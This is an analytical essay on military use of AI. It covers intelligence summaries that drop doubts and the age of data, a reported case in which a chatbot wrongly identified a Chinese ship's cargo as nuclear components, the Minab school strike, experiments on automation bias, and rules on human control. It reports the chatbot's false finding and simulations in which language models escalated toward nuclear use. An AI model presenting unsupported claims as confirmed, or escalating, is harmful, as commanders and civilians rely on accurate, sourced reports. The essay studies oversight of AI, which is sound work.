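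An AI summary can leave out analysts' doubts even when it gives a numerical probability. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* describes an essay about the night in 2011 when President Obama's advisers judged whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. They had much the same data but gave different estimates. The essay's author imagines an AI system that merges their views into a probability of 63.7%. The president would have a precise figure but would not know that his advisers disagreed, or why. The author also expects several agencies to use the same models. If they did, their agreement would not be independent confirmation.

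People lose information in the same ways when they brief one another, but a commander can ask an analyst what they saw and when. Asking the model produces more generated text, which also needs checking. Software can avoid the loss by attaching a source and an observation time to every sentence, though a busy reader still has to look at them.

### Three reports in one sentence

In a hypothetical case, the commander of a group of warships asks whether a mobile anti-ship missile launcher is at a particular harbour. The database holds three reports.

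| Report | Age of the observation | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite image | 26 hours | A truck beside a warehouse, "probably" a launcher |
| Intercepted telephone call | 9 hours | "The guest is still at the harbour"; the translator thinks the guest may be the launcher |
| Message from an ally | 26 hours, though it arrived 20 minutes ago | A launcher is at the harbour; the last line cites the same satellite image |

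A model might summarise these as "Multiple sources, the latest from this morning, confirm a mobile missile launcher at the harbour." Only the word "confirm" is plainly wrong, but the commander can no longer answer several important questions.

From the summary, the commander can't tell when anyone last saw the truck or how many separate observations there were. The last sighting was 26 hours ago, and a truck travelling at 40 km/h can be 240 km away after six hours. There were only two separate observations, an image and an ambiguous call, because the ally's message just repeats the image. The commander also can't tell that nobody saw a missile, or that the link between the "guest" and the launcher was a translator's guess.

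These gaps can change the decision. Suppose that before the reports the commander puts the chance of a launcher at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If the reports were three fresh, independent observations, each five times as likely with a launcher there as without one, the odds would rise to 125 to 9, a probability of 93%. But suppose the day-old image is only twice as likely if the launcher is still there as if it isn't, the call is one and a half times as likely, and the ally's message adds nothing. The odds are then 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. The commander might attack the harbour at 93%, but at 25% sending a drone to look would make more sense.

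A summary can hide a real threat in the same way. Suppose instead that the satellite image showed an empty harbour 26 hours ago and the ally's lookout saw a launcher arrive 20 minutes ago. The summary "Reports conflict on whether a launcher is present" would be accurate, but it would give the old observation the same weight as the new one, which nearly settles the question.

In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee measured some of these faults in civilian use by comparing scientific texts with 4,900 summaries of them by ten language models. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the texts supported, even when told to be accurate, and three of them did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of an overly broad statement were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Some summaries turned a past result into a general statement in the present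 tense. An intelligence summary would make a similar error if it changed "was at the harbour yesterday" to "is at the harbour".

Also in 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists assess about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants to questions about the news. The journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%, including outdated information, such as naming Francis as the current pope after he had died. Companies have since replaced the models in both tests with much stronger ones, so the error rates are probably too high for today's systems. The rates are also a poor guide to military use, because neither test used intercepted calls or satellite images.

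### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, describes a case in which an error of this kind reached military commanders. In the spring, during the war with Iran, US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had intelligence about the manifest, or cargo list, of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it.

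According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) from government databases. It wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

The military prepared to intercept the ship. CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), cited four unnamed sources. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the planned operation, officials looked into the report more closely and found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation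 off.

The second use of AI added no evidence, but it probably made the error more persuasive. An officer might have asked for the evidence behind a chatbot's claim about what was on board, but in a standard report the same claim looked like the work of an analyst who had examined the sources. If the report cited both the manifest and the intercepts, readers may also have thought that the two sources agreed, when only the chatbot had connected them.

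Accounts differ on how the chatbot got its material. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst gave it both the public and the secret information. If so, the analyst had the originals and could have checked the answer against them. Most accounts suggest that the chatbot retrieved the intercepts itself, in which case the analyst may never have seen the passages behind the finding.

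CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Access to databases of secret intercepts would suggest a government system. But according to Hindustan Times, a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so the distinction may make little difference to the chatbot's accuracy.

Lack of time is a weaker excuse here than in air defence. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 670 km in a day, so the people planning the operation probably had hours, perhaps days, to compare the report with the manifest. In June 1980, officers at several command posts checked NORAD's false missile counts against the sensors within minutes. Those officers knew that the counts came from a computer, but the people who received the report about the ship apparently did not know that AI had helped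 produce it.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not give the ship's destination either. The Pentagon and the command in Hawaii did not respond to CNN's questions. The published accounts don't explain what prompted the late check. It may have been a routine review before any boarding, in which case an existing safeguard caught the error, though very late, but the outcome depended much more on luck if one officer happened to have doubts.

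The claim that the report "almost started a war" also came from only one source. A boarding might have ended with an inspection, an apology and a Chinese protest, although armed men on a foreign ship could easily have caused something worse. One source told CNN that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but the accounts include no number, so the episode cannot show how common such errors are.

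If the ship had been carrying nuclear components, officials could have made the opposite mistake by dismissing the report because a chatbot helped to write it, and letting the cargo through. Knowing that AI was involved was a reason to check the manifest, which could show whether the claim was true.

### An old record in Minab

The best-documented use of stale intelligence in the war was the American missile attack on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

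The Pentagon's records still listed the school's site as a military compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that the school and base shared the compound in 2013, but that satellite images from 2016 showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. According to The Decoder, an analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. The images used for targeting were reportedly seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019 and should have shown the fence, so their age does not fully explain the error.

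AI did not create the outdated record, and in March officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a later Bloomberg investigation found that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which supplies Maven, replied that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are right, the staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider its job. Like the students in the flight simulator, they treated the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing was wrong.

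CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings that some records needed re-verification, and that commanders set those warnings aside to move quickly. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) adds that much of the intelligence for the first targets was more than ten years old. The published accounts do not establish whether staff using Maven could see the warnings. Staff may have been shown the age of the data without this preventing the strike, or they may have seen a target without its data's age, the most important fact about its record.

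It is also unclear how the school got onto the list. Klare reports a preliminary finding that it had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Albergotti's sources think the compound was probably already on a list that people had compiled over decades. The Pentagon's report might settle this, but in October officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest.

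### Speed, staff and cross-checking

The strongest figures in favour of Maven concern staff and speed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people and performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It also reports that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. The two claims may describe the same result, since 2,000 is 100 times 20. In the war with Iran, senior commanders reportedly got information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

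That speed reduces the problem of stale data. A commander who learns of a missile launcher five minutes after a drone detects it can still find it, but a day later it may have gone. Faster processing can therefore prevent both missed attacks and strikes on places the enemy has left. It doesn't help when the record itself is out of date, as at Minab, where the description that the software could deliver in seconds was ten years old.

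Speed also increases the number of decisions. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or one every four minutes. If one target record in 1,000 is seriously wrong, about 13 of those strikes will be mistakes. A slower campaign with the same error rate would result in fewer mistakes over the same period, but it would also leave more Iranian missiles and launchers in use.

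Supporters reply that AI could lower the error rate. Albergotti argues that a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have prevented the attack on the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. If such a check takes a person half an hour, checking the first day's 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or 25 hours each for a staff of 20 and 15 minutes each for a staff of 2,000. The smaller staff that makes Maven efficient is therefore too small to repeat the checks by hand, and software that compares every record with recent images and public maps would do checks that this staff cannot.

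Palantir has since updated Maven so that it can review the underlying intelligence again and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven had already found some anomalies this way, but not how many it found, how many were real or what it had overlooked.

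People would still have to check the targets the software flagged. If it flagged 5% of 1,000 targets and each took half an hour to check, the 50 cases would require 25 hours of work. Twenty people could finish in an hour and a quarter, but Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to CNN. One person would have needed the full 25 hours, which is longer than American forces took to strike all 1,000 targets.

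## Experiments on people checking AI advice, 2022 to 2026

Staff who use systems such as Maven are supposed to notice when the software is wrong. Since 2022 researchers have tested how well people do this, in experiments on groups including the general public, army cadets and radiologists. The two experiments closest to air defence used still pictures of aircraft, so neither tested how people handle late or outdated data.

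### Nine thousand people and ten aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. The clues were the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

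After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. The pictures partly or completely hid some of the features. In most rounds, participants then received advice from a supposed team member, either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could keep or change their answer. They read either that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or that it was still in training. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right. If right and wrong were equally likely, the advice was no better than a coin toss, but participants could not know this.

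Horowitz and Kahn measured reliance by how often people changed their answers. They also combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index from 0 to 1. In their statistical model, the chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for people in between, and fell to 16% for those with the most. They attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

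There is little evidence for the downward part of the curve. The model's coefficients give 16% only for a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. At 0.86, the highest score anyone achieved, they give about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

The location of the peak is also unclear. The raw averages peak at an index of about 0.2, close to the average participant's score, but the model's peak is at about 0.42, and more than three-quarters of participants scored lower than that. Learning more about AI would therefore make an average person rely on it less if the raw averages are right, but more if the model is right.

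Changing an answer after AI advice is not necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Those who got all five right changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

### The cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison included only AI advice and only the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to check that advice. They coded each trial by whether the advice was right and whether the person changed their answer to match the advice.

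| AI advice | Person changed their answer to match | Person did not |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Automation bias: cadets 3.9%, civilians 9.0% | Correct rejection |
| Right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion: cadets 44.4%, civilians 45.1% |

The percentages in the table are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice could not have led to the error being counted. Kahn and colleagues estimate that, when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex and other differences. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although it is based on only 20 errors by cadets.

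The figures for algorithm aversion are much less informative. The 44.4% is 229 of 516 trials, and only about half of the 516 can have contained correct advice. Taken literally, this means the cadets rejected almost 90% of the correct advice they received. More likely, the 229 include many trials in which the advice agreed with a cadet's correct first answer, so the cadet had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. The measure therefore doesn't show that the cadets rejected good advice as readily as the civilians did, or that rejecting good advice was a bigger problem than following bad advice.

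Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain why they followed wrong advice less often. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and working with machines, and they expect to use such systems in combat. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's benefits, but less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than people. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in training, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. This is a sensible habit, but it could not help them in the experiment because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

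Kahn and colleagues accept that the experiment cannot show that training made the difference. Their analysis gives some reason to doubt that knowledge of AI explains it, because a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for who was a cadet. West Point also selects its students, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Chatbots came into wide use in the three years between the surveys, so a civilian student in 2025 might also have been more wary. Kahn and colleagues reply that the task requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little.

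The design also made checking easier than it is for an air-defence crew. Participants saw a still picture, and the advice concerned that picture, so it was never late or out of date. The analysis left out the harder rounds, in which the picture completely hid one feature and nobody could be sure by looking. The experiment could not measure omission errors either, because the AI never omitted advice about something the person should have noticed.

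Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Patriot screen already shows the computer's label when the operator looks at it. Answering first may be one reason why even the civilians followed wrong advice far less often than the flight-simulator students of the 1990s, who followed 65% of their aid's false instructions.

### Better detection or more suspicion

A person who rejects more wrong advice may have become better at spotting errors or just more suspicious. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to separate the two. The signal here is an AI error rather than an enemy missile. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell wrong output from right output, and response bias is how readily they report an error.

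Suppose a system labels 100 objects and gets 10 wrong. An overseer who catches 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the correct labels will stop 6 errors and reject 9 correct labels. If the overseer becomes more suspicious but no better at telling wrong labels from correct ones, they might catch 80% of the errors, but the standard model implies that they will then reject about 24% of the correct labels. They would stop 8 errors and reject 22 correct labels. If some of those 22 labels identified missiles, the extra suspicion may lead to more deaths than it prevents.

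Warning people about automation bias could make them overcorrect and become biased against AI output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises this concern about a European Union law that requires AI providers to make overseers aware of automation bias. It adds that overcorrection may suit a law meant to reduce the risks posed by AI. That reasoning does not apply to missile defence, where ignoring a correct warning can be as dangerous as obeying a false one.

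In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), an even-handed attitude to advice works best when the overseer and the AI are about equally accurate. Accepting more advice helps if the AI is more accurate and can hurt if the overseer is. An operator should therefore accept less of a system's advice after it has lost a sensor.

An AI recommendation can also change how much evidence people require. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people in Britain whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no help, some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others got tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy was similar in every group, but people who got recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was there. The shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation.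 People given only the tools required about as much evidence as those who had no help.

If people's sensitivity is 1 on the scale that Benk and Miller use, the unaided group's threshold corresponds to finding 25% of the real themes and reporting 5% of the false ones. With a recommendation and an explanation, people would find 37% of the real themes and report 9% of the false ones. Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, but the unaided group was so cautious that it would have missed most of the themes. Whether the shift does harm depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, as with any other change in the decision threshold.

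Benk and Miller also conclude that expertise gives no protection, because people who knew more about the task detected themes better but shifted their thresholds just as much. Their participants were members of the public doing word puzzles, so this is weak evidence about trained officers. Participants took an average of 48.5 seconds when they explored the evidence without a recommendation, compared with 28.9 seconds when they received a plain recommendation. The staff who received the false report about the Chinese ship had time for the extra 20 seconds, but a Patriot crew often did not.

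### Experience, explanations and the order of events

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, about 45% of whom came from Horowitz and Kahn's survey. They conclude that professional experience is the best protection against automation bias, but experienced people can still be badly affected by it. In one of the experiments, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

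Those radiologists were fully trained and had the image in front of them, yet wrong advice misled them far more often than it misled the cadets. This is probably because a cadet could compare a wing with a drawing, while a radiologist had to judge how suspicious a patch of tissue looked. An officer deciding whether a truck in a satellite image is a missile launcher has a task closer to the radiologist's.

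Explaining the AI's reasoning does not reliably help. In another experiment in the review, maps highlighting what had influenced the AI made radiologists more accurate when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, the maps encouraged them to diagnose disease that was not there. Romeo and Conti found that both very simple and very complicated explanations can increase misplaced trust. They also cite a study of 731 people solving mazes, where explanations reduced overreliance when they made a hard answer easier to check.

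*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a better result from a simulation in which people managed uncrewed vehicles. Making the system's workings more visible helped participants use its advice correctly, but stating its confidence did not. Studies of experts in more realistic tasks have generally found benefits too. The findings are compatible if explanations help when they let the operator test the answer but do harm when they only make it more convincing. For example, the altitude plot in the TADMUS prototype would have let an operator test the claim that Flight 655 was descending, which a confidence score of 95% would not.

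Some people dispute that automation bias is the main problem. Three studies in the review, one of them with 124 police officers, found that people mostly followed advice that matched what they already believed. Such people would reject wrong advice when their own view was right, but would also reject a correct "airliner" label if they expected a fighter.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice often reduces the number of AI errors they accept, according to several of the reviewed experiments. However, some people then hold on to a wrong first judgement when the AI corrects them. Targets the AI misses may also be harder to catch than its false alarms. In five experiments on finding objects in images, Matzen and colleagues found that people had more trouble noticing that the AI had missed a target than that it had marked one wrongly. An overseer can examine a mark directly,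 but has to search the whole image again to find a missed target.

### Hurry, delay and missing sensors

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people comparing faces with the help of software relied on it more when they had less time. When the software was wrong, their accuracy fell by 44% under high time pressure, 45% under medium pressure and 31% under low pressure. These differences were not statistically significant, and the software made only two errors in each condition, so the results do not establish that time pressure makes errors harder to catch. Most people failed to overturn the software's errors even when they had the most time.

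Delaying AI advice can make teams more accurate. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), people received deliberately misleading AI advice either immediately or after a pause. With immediate advice, many made the same mistake, and combining their answers never raised team accuracy above 74%. With delayed advice, individuals were right only 61% of the time, but they had formed their own impressions first, so their errors overlapped less and teams of eight reached 100%. If their errors were fully independent, a majority vote among eight such people would be right only about 73% of the time. The method of combining answers or a small pool of participants may explain the difference.

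The pause delayed the AI's advice, not the data behind it. Stale data are a different problem, because the advice arrives promptly and looks current. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) used a defence game with 30 seconds for each decision, but the delay was in players' feedback on the results of their choices.

*Decision Age* (2026) studies old data directly, but in a computer model without human operators. The modelled system accepts a contact only when a set number of its sensors agree. In normal operation, a camera determines the age of 2.1% of decisions. Losing the camera raises the average age to 7.1 seconds and puts 62% of decisions over the permitted limit, because the system waits for slower sources. Without the radio broadcasts by which ships identify themselves, the average is 5.2 seconds and 31% of decisions are over the limit.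 If the rule requires every sensor to agree, losing one prevents the system from accepting any contact. An operator would see the same kind of symbol before and after the loss of the camera, unless the display showed the age of the data.

The participants in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), who work at sea, worried about bad advice from faulty sensors, jamming and false GPS signals, and about junior officers relying too much on AI advice. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues similarly found military personnel who trusted AI in principle but were conservative about how to use and oversee it. Such opinions may not predict what people do. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated AI advice lower in quality than human advice but still relied on it.

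*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) used a task closer to work at a real console. Participants classified objects by their speed, altitude, origin and response to an identification query, while the experimenters varied the workload. But the experimenters excluded 10 of the 28 participants in the first experiment for finishing less than 55% of the tasks. The workload may have affected these people most, so the results probably overstate how well people cope with it.

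### Whether trained people can oversee AI

Kahn and colleagues take the West Point results as early evidence that trained officers can use AI advice safely. They also cite researchers, including Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, who fear that operators will come to passively accept whatever the software produces. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly argues that the main danger of military AI is how people use it and over-rely on it, even when a person remains involved.

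Studies of people other than the cadets also support training. In a study of 210 nurses and doctors, covered in Romeo and Conti's review, those with specific training in wound care were less likely to agree with an AI's false assessments of wounds. Another study found that people checked more carefully after learning that the AI could make errors, but stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. Knowledge of the task and of the system's particular faults seems to help, and an army can teach both.

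The pessimists' best evidence is an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people trust automation more than they should when its output is hard to verify. It also found that they make this mistake more often with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong often enough to give an attentive person repeated chances to notice. A good military system would be wrong far less often, so its users would have less practice in catching errors and less reason to look for them. Operators in undersea threat detection may search entire sets of sonar data without finding a threat, according to *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*.

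*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views. It distinguishes between having the right information in time and being able to notice what it reveals. Training can improve the noticing, but it cannot supply a missing measurement. Suppose a system gives 100 wrong labels. If people can check all of them and perform as in the West Point comparison, civilians will follow about 18 and cadets about 8. If half of the wrong labels cannot be checked in time and everyone accepts those, the totals rise to about 59 and 54. Training then prevents less than a tenth of the errors, down from more than half.

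The cadets could instead reject every label they cannot check. That would avoid 50 errors, but if the unchecked labels are as accurate as the rest, it would also discard 450 correct labels.

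## Nuclear warning, AI and the rules on human control, 2024 to 2026

Nuclear-armed states publish little about AI in their missile-warning systems, and most public information concerns the United States. Few people there propose letting software launch nuclear weapons. Most of the debate is about the steps before a launch decision, where software could affect what a president hears in the few minutes available to decide.

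### Where AI enters the warning

A warning begins with detection, when satellites or radars sense an object and a computer forms a track. Verification means finding out whether the object is a missile and whether its launch is an attack. Someone then summarises the findings for the president, who decides whether to launch.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that American systems already use semi-automated software to detect and track possible launches, and that operators interpret the results. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to filter out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology, has since announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and look for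 connections that analysts miss. Northrop Grumman's software would mainly improve detection, while the Pentagon office's project would also cover verification.

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp write in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that, in the Pentagon's use of AI, nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office tasks. This is only partly reassuring, because intelligence analysis also feeds into nuclear decisions. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, writes in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that software for intelligence or targeting can influence how leaders interpret a warning or judge an enemy's intentions. A president could therefore receive an AI-written account of a crisis even if the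 warning centres used no AI.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that AI is also entering systems that predict when an enemy will launch a nuclear weapon, so that the United States can prevent it. The military calls this "left of launch". A false prediction would be harder to catch than a false report of missiles in flight. In 1979 officers could dismiss NORAD's warning because the satellites showed no launches, but that check can't disprove a prediction about a launch that hasn't happened yet.

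### Time saved and alarms removed

The best argument for AI in verification is that it could show sooner whether an alarm is real. Agahi suggests using software to compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, and to detect unusual patterns in sensor readings that may indicate faulty equipment. In November 1979, officers needed six minutes to dismiss a false alarm. If software reduced this to one minute, leaders warned of missiles ten minutes away would have nine minutes left instead of four.

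Fewer false tracks would also make the remaining alarms more believable. The warning system in the earlier example raised about 100 false alarms for each real attack. If a software filter removed 90% of the false alarms and wrongly discarded 1% of the real ones, about ten false alarms would remain for each real attack, and the chance that a given alarm was real would rise from 1% to 9%. Officers could also examine each alarm more closely. However, the share of attacks that go unreported would rise from 1% to 2%, and nobody would see the discarded alarms.

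Developers must partly guess how well such software would work in a nuclear attack, because they have no data from one and can test it only on ordinary missile launches and simulations. Comparing heat signatures might have shown that sunlight caused the false Soviet satellite warning in 1983. It would have helped little with the Norwegian launch of 1995, which involved a real rocket. Agahi accepts that judging whether a launch is a threat requires political and military context that software may lack. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that a neural network's conclusions are hard to explain, so an officer who doubts one may have no reasoning to check.

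### Too many reports, some of them true

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security researcher Herbert Lin argue that AI could bring about a nuclear war while people remain nominally in charge. They say warnings, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than leaders can digest them. Some will be false, but accurate reports can mislead too. In their hypothetical exercise, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, and a worried official sees this as a possible preparation.

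Slovic and Lin support this with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran, which a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner and without further American troop deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6% among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% among those told it would kill 2 million. They call this "psychic numbing", meaning people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims. When participants saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but 40% now supported one strike or the other.

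The participants had explicit casualty figures, so the experiment supports the claim that accurate information does not guarantee good judgement. The experiment is weaker evidence about AI or warnings, because no participant faced an alarm or a deadline. The side-by-side result may still matter for AI, because the designers of software that lists a president's options influence which ones the president compares.

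The concern about volume does not depend on psychology. If 40 reports arrive in ten minutes and an officer needs 30 seconds to read each, the officer can read only 20 of them in that time. In the earlier example, a ten-sentence AI summary had an 18% chance of containing at least one error. At that rate, three or four of the 20 reports the officer reads would contain an error.

More reports can also create false agreement. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical case in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike from a military exercise, another turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The label "exercise" is lost along the way, and an officer receives three consistent reports of the fictional strike.

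### Disobedience as a safeguard

According to the Russian-language summary in RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, the political scientist Nathan Orlando argues in a 2026 *Survival* article that human doubt, fear and caution have helped keep nuclear deterrence stable, because officers have ignored their instructions when an alarm made no sense. He argues that AI lacks this hesitation and copes badly with unfamiliar situations. He also cites simulations in which language models tended to escalate and, in rare cases, chose nuclear weapons. Those models were several generations older than today's, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

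Petrov is among his main examples. But Petrov reported a malfunction to headquarters, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, so he departed from procedure only if the procedure required him to pass on the system's warning unchanged. The officers who dismissed NORAD's false alarms, by contrast, mostly followed procedure by holding conferences and comparing sensors.

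Disobedience can also kill people, as it did when the Iranian operator fired on Flight 752 without permission. Orlando's cases therefore support letting an officer stop or question an alarm more strongly than they support departing from procedure in general. Even this narrower freedom is risky, because an officer could dismiss a real alarm.

Orlando recognises why some experts want more automation. Advanced weapons may cut decision time to as little as three minutes, and an AI "Dead Hand" would retaliate even if an attack destroyed the command system. He opposes letting AI make launch decisions, but accepts that nobody could guarantee compliance with a ban. He also thinks the suspicion that retaliation might be automatic could deter an attacker. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) likewise argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that automation could make nuclear threats more effective. The threat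 is credible because nobody can stop the machine, even after a false alarm.

### What the rules require of a person

The broadest American commitment dates from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* quotes the review's promise to keep a "human in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to steps before the decision. The commander of US nuclear forces repeated the policy to Congress in 2025.

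In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statements did not mention the information behind that decision. The US defence authorisation act of December 2024 made it national policy that AI should not undermine the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. This policy also covers the order and what follows it, not the information that leads to it.

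The January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapons generally. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and displays that trained operators can understand and that show the system's status. It does not require a person to approve every shot, and it exempts some supervised defences against sudden or mass attacks from a special review by senior officials.

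The United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It calls on states to train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The first version, in February, also called for human control over actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions. The version other states endorsed in November left this out.

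Governments have been negotiating at the United Nations over weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Under GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the group of government experts on these weapons, states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", test the weapons in realistic conditions, provide understandable displays and reduce automation bias as far as possible. ICRC (2026), a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross on the August 2026 draft, describes further requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

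The text was still changing in the final week. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged governments to link the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control", and to keep provisions that only a person could change a weapon's targets and that people could switch the weapon off. The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria regretted that the experts had deleted important paragraphs after late demands from a few delegations. Russia wanted each state to decide what form human control should take.

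In another United Nations transcript, from just before the report's adoption, the chair explained that whether the text covers a weapon depends on what the weapon can do, not on what it was designed for. On that reading, a Patriot battery might be covered because it has an automatic mode. In the same transcript, Turkey stated that "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

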